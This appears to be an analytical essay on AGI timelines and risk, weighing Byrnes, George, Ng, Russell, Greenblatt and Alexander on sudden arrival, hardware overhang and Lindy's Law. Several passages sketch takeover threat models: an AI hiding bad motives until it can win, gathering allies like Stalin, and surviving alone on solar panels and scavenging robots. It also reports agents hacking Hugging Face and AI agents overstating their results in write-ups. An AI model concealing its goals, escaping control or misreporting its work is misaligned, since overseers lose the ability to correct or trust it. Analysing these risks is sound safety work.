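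Whether AGI would be as easy to control as nuclear weapons depends largely on how much computing power it needs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and hard to hide. Inspectors would have something to look for if AGI needed a giant data centre, but Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AGI would run on roughly the hardware of a gaming computer. He bases this partly on George's own claim that such algorithms will learn from much less data than LLMs, though he concedes that learning from less data doesn't guarantee less computation. George's case for gradual adaptation is therefore harder to accept if his technology is as efficient as he hopes.

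Outsiders may also suffer most of the harm from a mistake. Byrnes compares careless AGI research to carbon emissions and to laboratories that handle dangerous germs, some of which would need to spend billions of dollars a year on insurance to cover the risk they impose. Governments often correct this problem by making companies pay for the damage they cause, which could work well for the smaller accidents George expects. It could not work for a catastrophe, because no company could pay the damages and the courts that would award them might no longer exist.

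Cancer is still hard to cure, even though everyone wants a cure and doctors have plenty of patients to study. Byrnes worries that giving an AGI reliably good motives will stay hard in the same way, even when researchers have AGIs to experiment on. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, but George's argument needs the problem to become easier once those experiments are possible. In the table, it amounts to moving down a row or two.

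Unlike most of these problems, such as the ozone hole, AGI could also respond to attempts to control it. An AI with goals of its own could bribe people, make allies and set its opponents against one another, as human conspirators do. Byrnes gives the example of Stalin, who could not have overpowered the rest of Russia by himself but came to rule it because he was good at gathering supporters. Nobody decided to give him that much power, so deciding not to give AIs power might not be enough to stop them from gaining it.

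### Keeping AI as a tool

George hopes more specifically that AI will remain a tool that serves people. Byrnes tests this hope by asking whether AGIs will eventually found and run almost all companies. An owner could keep control and only ask an AGI for advice, but a competitor could let thousands of AGIs each run a business without supervision. The owner's company would be slower, and its human managers would make worse decisions than the AGIs they overruled. A law against AI executives would not help much, because companies could hire a person to sign the papers.

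Byrnes argues well that competition would push people to supervise AI less, but he overstates how certain competition is to prevail. Airliners can fly themselves for most of a journey, but the law still requires pilots. Regulators can insist on human control where they can monitor and punish companies, and customers may insist on it too. Regulators and customers would have more trouble with a firm that kept a human supervisor but gave them nothing to decide. Byrnes also assumes AGIs so capable that human oversight only gets in the way. George might reply that people will have decades to develop better oversight while AI systems are weaker.

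### A short warning and a wasted one

People may not recognize those decades as a warning. Byrnes points out that George believes he is laying the foundations of AGI now, and hardly anyone outside his field is paying attention. A new method attracts notice only once it outperforms LLMs and starts to cause trouble. The time to adapt runs from then until the new systems could permanently escape human control. Byrnes thinks this could be a couple of years or no time at all, partly because the computers to run a better algorithm already exist. George said in the interview that AGI would not develop infinitely fast. Byrnes replies that its development could be slower than that and still too fast for preparation to help.

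If Byrnes is right about the interval, a late arrival helps very little if people wait for trouble before they act. They would start 15 years of work two years before the danger, whether it comes in 2031 or 2061, so the median arrival date makes no difference. Uncertainty about L, the length of the preparations, helps only slightly. If the median length is 15 years and the preparations are equally likely to finish in each year they are still under way, the chance of finishing within two years is about 9%.

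Byrnes also doubts that a capable AI with bad motives would reveal them early. People planning a coup usually behave loyally until they expect to win, rather than staging a weak attempt first for practice. An AI might do the same, so the danger could grow for years without the visible problems getting any worse. But plotters often misjudge their chances, which is why so many coups fail, and it might take many versions of an AI before one was good at hiding its intentions.

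Some of what George and Shah expected has happened since 2024. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face years before most skeptics expect AGI, and nobody died. This is the kind of minor failure that people are supposed to learn from. LeCun may be right to blame leaky test environments, and better ones are worth having, but Byrnes had predicted that people would fix each small problem narrowly and take its smallness as proof that nothing larger was coming. Commentators who mocked early Covid-19 warnings reasoned similarly, comparing the few deaths so far with deaths from flu while infections grew exponentially. Lessons learned from LLMs also may not apply to a different architecture.

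Governments can also waste a warning. Byrnes recalls that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government prevented scientists from testing people for the virus. Vaccine development is a counterexample. The virus's genetic sequence became public in January 2020, and regulators in several countries had authorised vaccines by the end of that year. But much of the work behind those vaccines predated the pandemic, because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and ways to deliver genetic instructions to human cells.

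### Mars and the asteroid

Andrew Ng, who has led AI research at Google and at the Chinese company Baidu, made the best-known argument for leaving the problem to later generations. In 2015, Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reported him saying that he saw no "realistic path from the stuff we work on today" to the disasters that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were warning about. He said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The online post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI) reproduces a longer passage. In it, he allowed that Mars might be crowded and polluted in hundreds of years, and that this would then be a pressing problem, but he thought it was "not productive to work on that right now".

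*The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that Ng repeated the comparison with Mars but granted that dangerously intelligent robots were possible some day. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quoted a version ending "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out" and contrasted it with an open letter in which 116 technology leaders asked the United Nations to act on autonomous weapons. Those weapons are a much nearer danger than superintelligence, and the comparison hardly applies to them.

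Ng's advice makes sense if his dates are right. If the median arrival time is 300 years away and preparation takes 15 years, people who start now have a 97% chance of being ready in time, and people who wait half a century still have an 86% chance. But in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, he put AI that can do any intellectual task a person can do decades away. If that means a median of 30 years, waiting half a century cuts the chance of being ready from 71% to 22%. In 11 years, his estimate of the time remaining fell by far more than 11 years, and anyone who relies on a distant date has to allow for revisions of that size.

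Russell gives the fullest reply in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, adapted from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. His example of a distant danger that needs work now is a large asteroid found to be on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Governments would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take to learn to deflect it.

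Russell also rejects the comparison with Mars, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments are already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thinks a closer comparison is a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

The asteroid analogy shows that a distant arrival is not in itself a reason to wait. It is less useful for deciding how much to do now, because the asteroid has a known arrival date and is certain to hit, and neither is true of AGI. It also doesn't answer Ng's better point, which was about whether early work can be productive. Astronomers who found an asteroid could begin by measuring its orbit, but in 2015 nobody knew how an AGI would be designed, so it was less clear what work to begin. The computer scientist Michael Littman, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also quote, thought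 that proposing specific safety mechanisms for AGI was like designing airbags before anyone had thought of the car.

Littman's objection lowers the value of an early start without removing it. Suppose work done in the first ten years is only half as productive as later work. After those ten years, people have done the equivalent of five years' preparation and need ten more years. If the median arrival time is 20 years, their chance of being ready is 50%, compared with 59% if early work is fully productive and 42% if they wait. If early work is worthless, they have wasted money but are no less ready than if they had waited. Littman's own example should also make a skeptic uneasy, because airbags became common about a century after cars began doing the harm that made them necessary, and people could survive that delay only because no single crash could kill everyone.

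Russell proposes looking for an alternative to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and it pursues that objective as well as it can. He traces the danger to this model because people cannot write down everything they care about, so a capable enough machine would do damage wherever its objective was incomplete. This work can start now because it doesn't depend on knowing which architecture will produce AGI. It does assume that AGI will pursue objectives, but that is a much weaker assumption than Littman's comparison suggests.

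### Preparation or complacency

Expecting a delay seems to lead some people to prepare and others to relax. Some who doubt that LLMs will reach AGI are preparing anyway. George's company Vicarious contributed to an open letter on making AI beneficial and to its list of research topics, which ranged from legal rules for self-driving cars to methods for verifying software. Astera's *Neuro & AGI* warns of "a real risk" that AI could destroy what people care about, and lists AI safety as one of three parts of its programme, alongside neuroscience and brain-inspired AI. Byrnes has worked for Astera too.

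*The basic argument for AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that reasonable uncertainty requires at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. In January 2026, a commenter replied that LLMs lack abilities such as learning to plan, so their progress is no evidence that AGI is near, and that any given decade should start with a probability far below 1%. That starting point treats all decades alike, including those before computers existed. Billions of dollars are now going into several routes to AGI, so the present decade should get a higher probability than the average decade.

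People who expect AGI soon seem readier to act. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a statement by more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies, calling for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of AI development. But this is weak evidence that expecting AGI soon makes people readier to act. The signatories also know more about the technology than most people, and fearing AI may lead people to expect it sooner, just as expecting it sooner may lead them to fear it.

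Older problems suggest that long notice is easy to waste. The programmer Bob Bemer warned in the 1970s that computers storing years as two digits would fail in 2000, but most organisations left the repairs to the last few years of the century. They finished in time because the deadline was exact and everybody knew what would count as a repair. Climate scientists have also given decades of notice, but without a single deadline, and the world still emits far more carbon dioxide than it did when they began. AGI has no known arrival date, and researchers disagree about what being ready would mean, so it seems more like climate change than the year 2000 problem.

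Russell also objects to Pinker's trust in the safety culture of advanced societies. He argues that such a culture consists of people who look for ways things could fail and then prevent those failures. George's forecast that society will adapt therefore depends on some people not being reassured by it.

The value of a later arrival also depends on what happens during the delay, and George is trying to shorten it. If his programme moved the median arrival time from 20 years to 15, the chance of having 15 years to prepare would fall from 59% to 50%. McCaleb hopes that the same research will help with safety, because systems built on the brain's principles might be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". Byrnes expects almost no help from research on the cortex, since he thinks people's innate social drives arise mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He would like George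 to work out how to build good motives into a brain-like AGI before returning to the cortex.

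## Whether a new architecture could arrive suddenly and be more dangerous

The worked example assumed that AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, whatever its architecture. Byrnes thinks AGI from a new architecture would be much more dangerous than AGI built from LLMs, partly because it would take everyone by surprise. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a small group could take a new method from results nobody cares about to superintelligence in two years at most, and conceivably in a single training run. By superintelligence he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. "Foom" is slang for this kind of sudden rise.

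Before LLMs, the safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used to warn of a "brain in a box in a basement" that would improve itself into a superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance expect LLMs to lead smoothly to superintelligence, and he complains that many of them find the old scenario laughable. He still accepts most of it, though in his version the AI does not have to improve itself.

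### From the human cortex to a surprise

Byrnes begins with the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as proof that a very different learning method exists. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and he describes it as a nearly uniform learning system that starts out more or less blank. People used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets, which had little to do with life on the African savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. A correct and complete theory would let someone write a program with all the abilities of the cortex. Nobody has written such a program, so Byrnes concludes that the method has not yet been discovered.

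This is the best-supported part of his argument. Anyone who thinks the brain is a physical system has to accept that some physical process can produce general intelligence from one childhood's experience. It is less certain that this process differs much from deep learning. One reader of the essay replied that people might not recognise a familiar algorithm if they saw it in brain tissue, and cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning researchers have already discovered much of how the cortex works. Another reader suspected that the cortex does much the same job as a transformer, and that LLMs mainly lack an equivalent of the structures beneath the cortex. If so, AGI might be an LLM with equivalents of those structures added.

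Byrnes argues that the method is fairly simple. The human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which have to specify everything from the brain to the hair follicles, so the instructions for learning cannot be very long. One objection is that somebody would have found a simple method by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive so late and so suddenly, but he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that appeared in 2025.

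The genome argument limits how complicated the method can be but doesn't show that it will be easy to find. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on the essay that 30 pages could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet developers needed years to get from that core to today's systems. The suitcase wheels example is also compatible with the method remaining undiscovered for another century.

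The claim about computing power has much less support. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AGI would need a thousandth of that. Ten H100s, the data-centre chips he expects researchers to use, could do this in about three weeks at full speed. He acknowledges that the guess rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he refers readers to his earlier work instead of defending it in the essay. Memory is an obvious difficulty, because the brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and storing one byte for each would take about 3,000 times the memory of a top gaming card. His claim holds only if most of that storage is unnecessary, which nobody can check until somebody understands the algorithm.

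His most unusual claim is that the new method would need very little research to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. He suggests 0 to 30 person-years, whereas "AI 2027" estimated millions. Because LLMs imitate human writing, they become useful early but then, he thinks, struggle to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to build its own understanding, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. Most of the effort would go into getting it to use language and do valuable intellectual work. After that, developers could enlarge it, speed it up, copy it and merge what the copies had learned. About 100,000 papers on the details of the brain would suddenly make sense and could help with any remaining gaps.

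Byrnes also challenges critics to name an obstacle that would hold up progress at that stage, and says he cannot see one. His not seeing one is weak evidence, because researchers often discover obstacles only when they run into them. The comparison with AlphaZero also favors his argument, because AlphaZero always received the correct result of each game and could lose millions of games with almost no consequences. An AI learning to run a company or a biology laboratory would get slower and less clear feedback.

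One reader complained that the essay mixes fairly uncontroversial claims, such as LLMs being far from the limits of efficiency, with claims "justified only by Steven's intuition", such as a small group that few people are watching getting there suddenly. That description is a little unfair to the essay's comparison with AlphaZero, but it fits the essay's numbers.

The basement scenario needs all of these premises, so moderate doubts about each can make the scenario unlikely. Suppose someone is 90% confident that a very different method exists, 60% confident that it is simple if it exists, and 50% confident in each of the two remaining premises if the earlier ones hold. The probability that all the premises hold is then 13.5%. A method that needed a giant data centre could still arrive suddenly, but only a rich company or a government could build it.

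### Would weaker versions come first?

Greenblatt expects the new method to be weak and inefficient at first. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, somebody will use a far larger set of chips to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Engineers would also combine early versions with LLMs, or train them on human writing, to make them useful sooner. Investors and governments could then notice these early systems.

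Another commenter argued that evolution supports this, because it works by small steps that each have to be useful. If the brain's learning method consists of, say, 20 separate innovations, researchers might reach a weak AGI after finding a few and then spend years on the rest. A third commenter disagreed, because copying a finished design is different from evolving one. Engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may get nothing from it until the last piece is in place.

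Byrnes accepts that weaker versions will come first but, as in his reply to George, expects them to attract little attention until they outperform LLMs. If so, each improvement in LLMs raises the standard a rival must meet to be noticed, which leaves people less warning. He also doubts that human text would help. In his example, a module in Alice's brain makes her repeat whatever Bob says in the same situation, so she stops answering "huh?" and working out what he meant. Greenblatt replied that LLMs do more than repeat, since training on miscellaneous code improves them at many other things.

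The money raised in 2026 suggests, contrary to Byrnes, that investors notice new methods before they beat LLMs. Transformer reports that AMI Labs raised its billion dollars without any plan for revenue, and that Ineffable Intelligence, which wants to build superintelligence through trial and error with no human data, did not yet have a product. But the decisive idea might come from an academic group nobody has funded, and investors' interest doesn't put safety measures in place.

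Byrnes compares LLMs to the older Go programs and the new method he expects to AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison implies LLMs will first do a large share of human work, and that a successor with enormous computing resources will then pass the best people over a year or two. That would be alarming, but it would not come from a small project with little computing power. Greenblatt added that programs took many years to cross the range of human ability in both chess and Go. He estimates that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from the level of a skilled player to far beyond any human.

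Research on LLMs gives mixed evidence. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured the contributions of important innovations by removing them in small-scale experiments. These innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and the paper estimated that others in the literature added less than another tenfold. MIT FutureTech's *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai* explains that most of the improvement came from a few changes, including the switch to the transformer, whose benefits grow as developers use more computation.

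Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, draws on this work to argue that, apart from the transformer, the core learning algorithm of LLMs has become less than ten times more efficient since 2018. He thinks this supports a sudden arrival, because it suggests that researchers get close to the best a new method can do soon after they find it, instead of improving it slowly for decades. He calls the evidence weak and says he has no experience training LLMs.

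The same research also creates a problem for Byrnes. If a better method's advantage shows up mainly at large scale, a group with ten chips might never discover it, and a company with a large data centre would find it first. Byrnes answers that a brain-like method would depend much less on data and computation, but this answer relies on the guess he didn't defend.

In another comment, Greenblatt put the chance of the basement scenario at about 3%. He defined it as a team with less computing power than 32 H100s going from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. He also considered a milder surprise, a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress. He gave about a 10% chance of such a jump before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at some point before extreme superintelligence. He thinks people in AI safety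 underrate that possibility.

### Hardware overhang

A new method could spread quickly, even if it was inefficient at first, because the chips to run it already exist. This existing computing power, which a better method could use immediately, is called hardware overhang. Without it, developers would have to wait for new factories, data centres and power stations before they could take full advantage of a discovery.

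A human brain may perform roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and GPT-4's training used nearly 70 times as many. A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated in 2025 that a training run of 3 × 10²³ operations cost about $200,000, and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. At $200,000 each, a startup with a billion dollars could pay for 5,000 such runs, so small companies no longer lack the computing power to test ideas on the scale of a human brain.

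If somebody then finds a method that works but is 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, one training run would cost about $200 million at the 2025 price. This supports Greenblatt's view that a large company would be the first to succeed. The next stage could be quick, because each time researchers doubled the method's efficiency, the same chips could train a system with twice the effective computation. If running the system also took less computation, they could run more copies. Byrnes expects there to be enough chips for hundreds of millions of AGIs, each thinking at human speed.

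The longer a better method takes to arrive, the larger the overhang becomes, as long as companies keep buying chips. The money that a skeptic considers wasted on LLMs therefore pays for the computers that a better method would run on. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 instead of 2030 has 20 more years to prepare but should also expect AI capabilities to rise faster once the method appears.

This effect has limits. Chips become obsolete within several years, and companies would stop replacing them if LLMs disappointed investors badly enough. A new architecture might also run poorly on today's chips, which are optimised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Developing and manufacturing a different chip would take years, during which people could see that the new architecture was coming.

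Nobody knows whether a lifetime's computation is the right amount, either. Another reader asked why researchers should not expect to need an amount closer to evolution's, since evolution shaped the brain before any baby began to learn. The commenter gave some weight to both estimates, but less to evolution's because evolution searches so wastefully. If researchers had to repeat much of that search, today's data centres would be far too small and there would be no overhang.

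### Why expect a breakthrough soon?

Many people expect AGI soon mainly because LLMs have succeeded, so a skeptic can fairly ask what remains of that expectation if LLMs stall. One reader told Byrnes that there would then be no compelling reason to expect a much better method within 5 or 10 years, and called this "a big sigh of relief". Neuroscience is an old field, and neuroscientists have not found the brain's central algorithm, if there is one.

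Byrnes wrote in 2025 that the next method would probably take 5 to 25 years. To show how fast AI can advance, he noted that GPT-4 came only five years after the first LLMs in 2018, and that developers spent part of that time building data centres and training experts that the next method could reuse. But those five years came after the transformer was invented. The reader's doubt was about how long the next method will take to invent, and past changes of method are better evidence of that than the speed of LLM progress.

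The commenter who made the cost estimate gave a different reason why a new architecture might arrive within a decade. Researchers can, for the first time, afford to run many experiments that each use as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, and far more researchers are looking for new ideas. The commenter still put the chance of AGI in the following ten years at only about 20% if LLM progress fizzled out. That is too high to ignore, but much lower than the estimates of people who expect LLMs to succeed.

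So far, attempts to replace the transformer have not produced a large jump in performance. One reader listed several rivals, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, that match the transformer but don't substantially exceed it. The reader inferred that they all share a bottleneck and that most progress comes from scale. Another reader answered that the whole approach might be the bottleneck. All of these systems are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text by making small adjustments to their connections. Their results are good evidence that rearranging such a network will not suddenly produce AGI, but we can't infer much from them about methods that learn in some other way.

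### LLMs that help to invent their successor

LLMs could help discover the architecture that replaces them and leads to AGI. A skeptic could then be right about the limits of LLMs, and AGI could still arrive soon. Transformer quotes Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, on continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. He says scaling might not give LLMs this ability directly, but a scaled-up LLM "might invent a way" to provide it, because it would be a researcher. He doesn't expect this soon, since he thinks LLMs will struggle to go beyond the methods that produced them. Others are betting on automated AI researchers within a year or two.

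Byrnes expects LLMs to help only in the way that search engines and programming libraries have. He may be right, partly because new learning methods are hard to test. Mathematicians can check a finished proof line by line, but finding out whether a promising learning method works may take months of expensive experiments.

Evidence points to rapid but uneven progress in AI agents' ability to do AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the in-house research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues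 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find rapid progress in tests of public models by the evaluation group METR, and warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

None of those tasks amounts to inventing a new method. The research group Epoch AI tested that more directly in an experiment described by Owen and Bye (2026) in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. AI agents had to match the gains from a recent human invention they had never seen, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The better of the two models achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that newer models given research from Epoch's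 own work also fell short, tending to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts.

The experiment was demanding because Epoch compared the agents with one successful paper, and many human researchers given the same problem and budget would also have failed. But the invention was a fairly modest change to how developers train LLMs, and a new architecture for general intelligence would probably require much more originality. Models of late 2026 are therefore good evidence that coding and experiments will speed up, but much weaker evidence that an LLM will come up with the crucial idea.

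Agents could bring a new architecture much sooner just by speeding up coding and experiments, even if they contribute no ideas. If the architecture is 20 years of research away and agents make coding and experiments ten times faster, the wait falls to 11 years if those tasks are half of the work, and to about 16 years if they are a fifth. A skeptic who accepts that LLMs are excellent programmers should therefore expect rival routes to arrive somewhat earlier than they otherwise would.

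A successor found in this way would probably come from a leading AI company, because those companies have the best agents and the most chips. Governments already know these companies, and they would have seen LLMs become strong researchers first. But the company could move from discovery to large-scale training without raising money or building anything, so the overhang would be greatest at the company that made the discovery.

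### Would AGI from a new architecture be more dangerous?

A sudden arrival would raise the risk by removing the chance to learn from weaker systems. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, transformative AI might arrive while conventional wisdom still put it 30 years away, and researchers would have had to prepare the whole theory of alignment without trial and error. One advantage, according to the post, is that a single developer would control the process and could do everything right without lobbying governments. This is reassuring only if the developer is careful and already knows how to do everything right.

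Byrnes adds that people could not count on the new AI to help with its own alignment. He thinks that by the time it was clever enough to help, turning it into a superintelligence would take only a little more tinkering, while alignment would still need new and difficult ideas. Developers would have to stop at that point and use their lead for safety work, and he thinks this would give them months rather than years.

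The overhang could also remove a practical safeguard. A reader argued that an AI could not kill everyone early on without shutting itself down, because the electricity grid would fail within weeks. Byrnes described an AI running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots that scavenge more chips and panels from empty houses. Solar panels last for about 30 years, so the AI would not have to hurry. The reader, who had overlooked the solar panel, agreed that such an AGI could slowly rebuild what it needed. But the example assumes that AGI can run on a single chip. An AGI that needed a whole data centre would depend on people for much longer.

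The new system might also have worse motives. LLMs learn from human writing, and Marblestone thinks they absorb a rough average of human values that developers can then adjust. He says people may have "dodged a bullet" by building LLMs before systems that learn from a blank slate by maximising a reward. A system that learned entirely by trial and error would lack that starting point, like the program in the boat race, but it would be far more capable. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be much more prone to scheming and deception than LLMs.

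Training on human writing is an imperfect protection, since that writing is full of lies and cruelty as well as kindness. LLM developers also increasingly rely on rewards for completing tasks, so the difference between the two routes may be shrinking. If this makes LLMs more dangerous, cD rises toward cO, and the smaller gap between them is no reason for less concern.

Some new designs could be safer. In older symbolic AI, people could follow the rules a program used to make decisions, and a system that kept its concepts and goals in a readable form would be easier to inspect and correct. But the symbolic designs now attracting money combine symbolic rules with an LLM, which would remain opaque. Byrnes warns that researchers often advertise replacements for LLMs as more "controllable" or "interpretable", and believes that most of these researchers are sincere but mistaken.

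How much any of this should worry a skeptic depends on how likely a sudden arrival is. Suppose AGI from another architecture carries a 70% risk of catastrophe if it arrives suddenly and a 20% risk if it arrives gradually. With the other numbers as in the worked example:

| Chance that AGI from another architecture arrives suddenly | Average risk of that AGI (cO) | Total risk before doubting deep learning | Total risk after doubting it |
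|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 14.3% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 30% | 15.3% | 11.6% |
| 57% | 48.5% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| 90% | 65% | 18.8% | 22.1% |

Doubt about deep learning raises the total risk only if the chance that a new architecture arrives suddenly is above about 57%. Byrnes's view implies a higher figure, while Greenblatt's estimates, which cover all routes to general AI, suggest a much lower one. Even at 20%, the doubt lowers the total risk by only 3.7 percentage points, compared with 5.7 if a sudden arrival is impossible. A skeptic may think deep learning will fail because it needs too many chips, and cite the brain as evidence that something far more efficient exists. That doubt lowers the total risk by less, because an efficient method is also the kind most likely to arrive suddenly.

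## What past changes of method suggest about the timing of the next one

The chance that a new architecture produces AGI by 2050 depends on how soon somebody invents it, and earlier changes of method are some of the only evidence about that. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander uses this evidence to argue that even if LLMs can never become AGI and the world has to wait for a "new paradigm", AGI is not far enough away to ignore.

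Alexander treats AI methods as a family tree. Its landmarks are neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers, 1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and models that reason step by step before they answer (2024). Any two of today's chatbots have a recent common ancestor. A skeptic thinks AGI will branch off further back, and Alexander asks how much further. LeCun would go back to just before the transformer. Marcus would go back further, because he wants to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely be a neural network, because the brain is one.

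He then estimates the wait with "Lindy's Law", a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects an equally revolutionary idea in about nine years. He expects an idea as large as deep learning in sixteen. He puts a 25% chance on the transformer-sized idea arriving within three years, and the same chance on the larger one arriving within five. Many people who believe in LLMs expect AGI about that soon.

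### Where the rule comes from

Suppose breakthroughs of a given size happen at a constant rate, λ per year, but nobody knows what λ is. If λ is high, a long stretch without a breakthrough is unlikely, so every quiet year is evidence that λ is low. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, start from a prior that favours no particular time scale. After one breakthrough and T quiet years, the probability density for λ is T·e^(−λT). For any given λ, the chance of another t quiet years is e^(−λt). Averaging over all the possible rates gives

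∫ e^(−λt) · T·e^(−λT) dλ = T/(T + t)

The chance of a breakthrough within t years is therefore t/(T + t). It reaches 25% when t is a third of T and 50% when t equals T. Alexander's figures of three years and five years come from this calculation.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gets the same long-run result from a different prior, in which every rate from zero up to some maximum is equally likely. He points out that the process itself need not change as it ages. An atom of an unknown radioactive element is no more stable after a year without decaying, but an observer has reason to think the element decays slowly.

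The rule also gives long delays a lot of weight. It gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years for another idea as large as the transformer, and the average wait is infinite because a few extremely long delays dominate it. The rule therefore supports neither a skeptic who expects nothing important before 2100 nor someone who is sure of AGI by 2035. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that everyone should have a very broad timeline rather than a short or long one.

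### How much one interval can show

"You're making a statistical argument with n=1", one reader of Astral Codex Ten complained. The single number also depends on which landmark comes before the branch. Here is the rule applied to most of Alexander's list:

| Latest landmark of the size needed | Years since | Chance of another within 5 years | Chance of another by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 71% | 92% |
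| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 56% | 86% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 36% | 73% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 24% | 60% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 8% | 29% |

In the worked example, doubt about deep learning cut its chance of producing the first AGI by 2050 to 10%. Suppose AGI needs only one more advance and would follow it immediately. If the advance has to be as large as deep learning, the rule gives other architectures 60% of the remaining 90 percentage points, and the total risk of catastrophe is 13.2%, barely lower than the 14.3% before the doubt. If the advance has to be as large as the multi-layer perceptron, the total is 7.8%. There is no agreed way to measure the size of an advance, so a skeptic can choose either assumption without making an obvious mistake.

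Using more of the history improves the estimate a little. Sevilla and Erdil also have a formula that uses several past events. If S landmarks have occurred in the T years since the earliest of them, the chance of another within t years is 1 − (1 + t/T)^(−S). Counting only 1967, 2010 and 2017, the chance of another landmark within five years is 22%, and it reaches 50% after about 15 years instead of nine. But this formula assumes a constant rate, and the gaps between those landmarks were 43 years and then seven. Another reader raised this point against Alexander, arguing that the gaps are shrinking and that the next one should be shorter than his rule implies.

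Alexander also thinks the next change of method could come sooner than past ones suggest. He argues that fields usually add enough researchers to make up for easy ideas running out, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has added them faster than that. Suppose the number of researchers has doubled every three years since 2017. Nine years of work would then equal about 3.8 years at today's staffing, and if staffing stayed level, the chance of a transformer-sized idea within five years would rise from 36% to 57%. If ideas became harder to find as fast as the number of researchers grew, the chance would return to 36%. Most of the new researchers work on LLMs, though, so the search for alternatives has grown much less than the field has. This weakens Alexander's case for a faster arrival, but it also makes nine years without such an idea weaker evidence that alternatives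 are hard to find.

### Geysers and dogs

In an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander defends Lindy's Law as the default for people who know nothing about a process. He imagines walking past a geyser with a sign saying it last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because it would mean the walker had arrived at the very end of the geyser's cycle. If the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

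The astrophysicist Richard Gott made this style of argument famous by applying it to Broadway plays, the Berlin Wall and the human species. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008) explains the flaw in it. Before reading the sign, someone who arrives at a random moment has an even chance of being in the first half of the cycle. Once they know the geyser's age, that chance depends on what they already believed about how long geysers wait, and arriving at random adds nothing.

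To illustrate this, in 1999 the physicist Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked out the six over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each of them an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it would die before then, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets. He concludes that the rule gives the best available guess only when a process has no identifiable time scale.

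Checking the rule against the history of AI would not provide evidence for it. For dates picked at random from that history, the rule's predicted wait will be too short about half the time and too long the other half. The same would be true of any history, because half of all dates fall in the first half of the interval between two changes.

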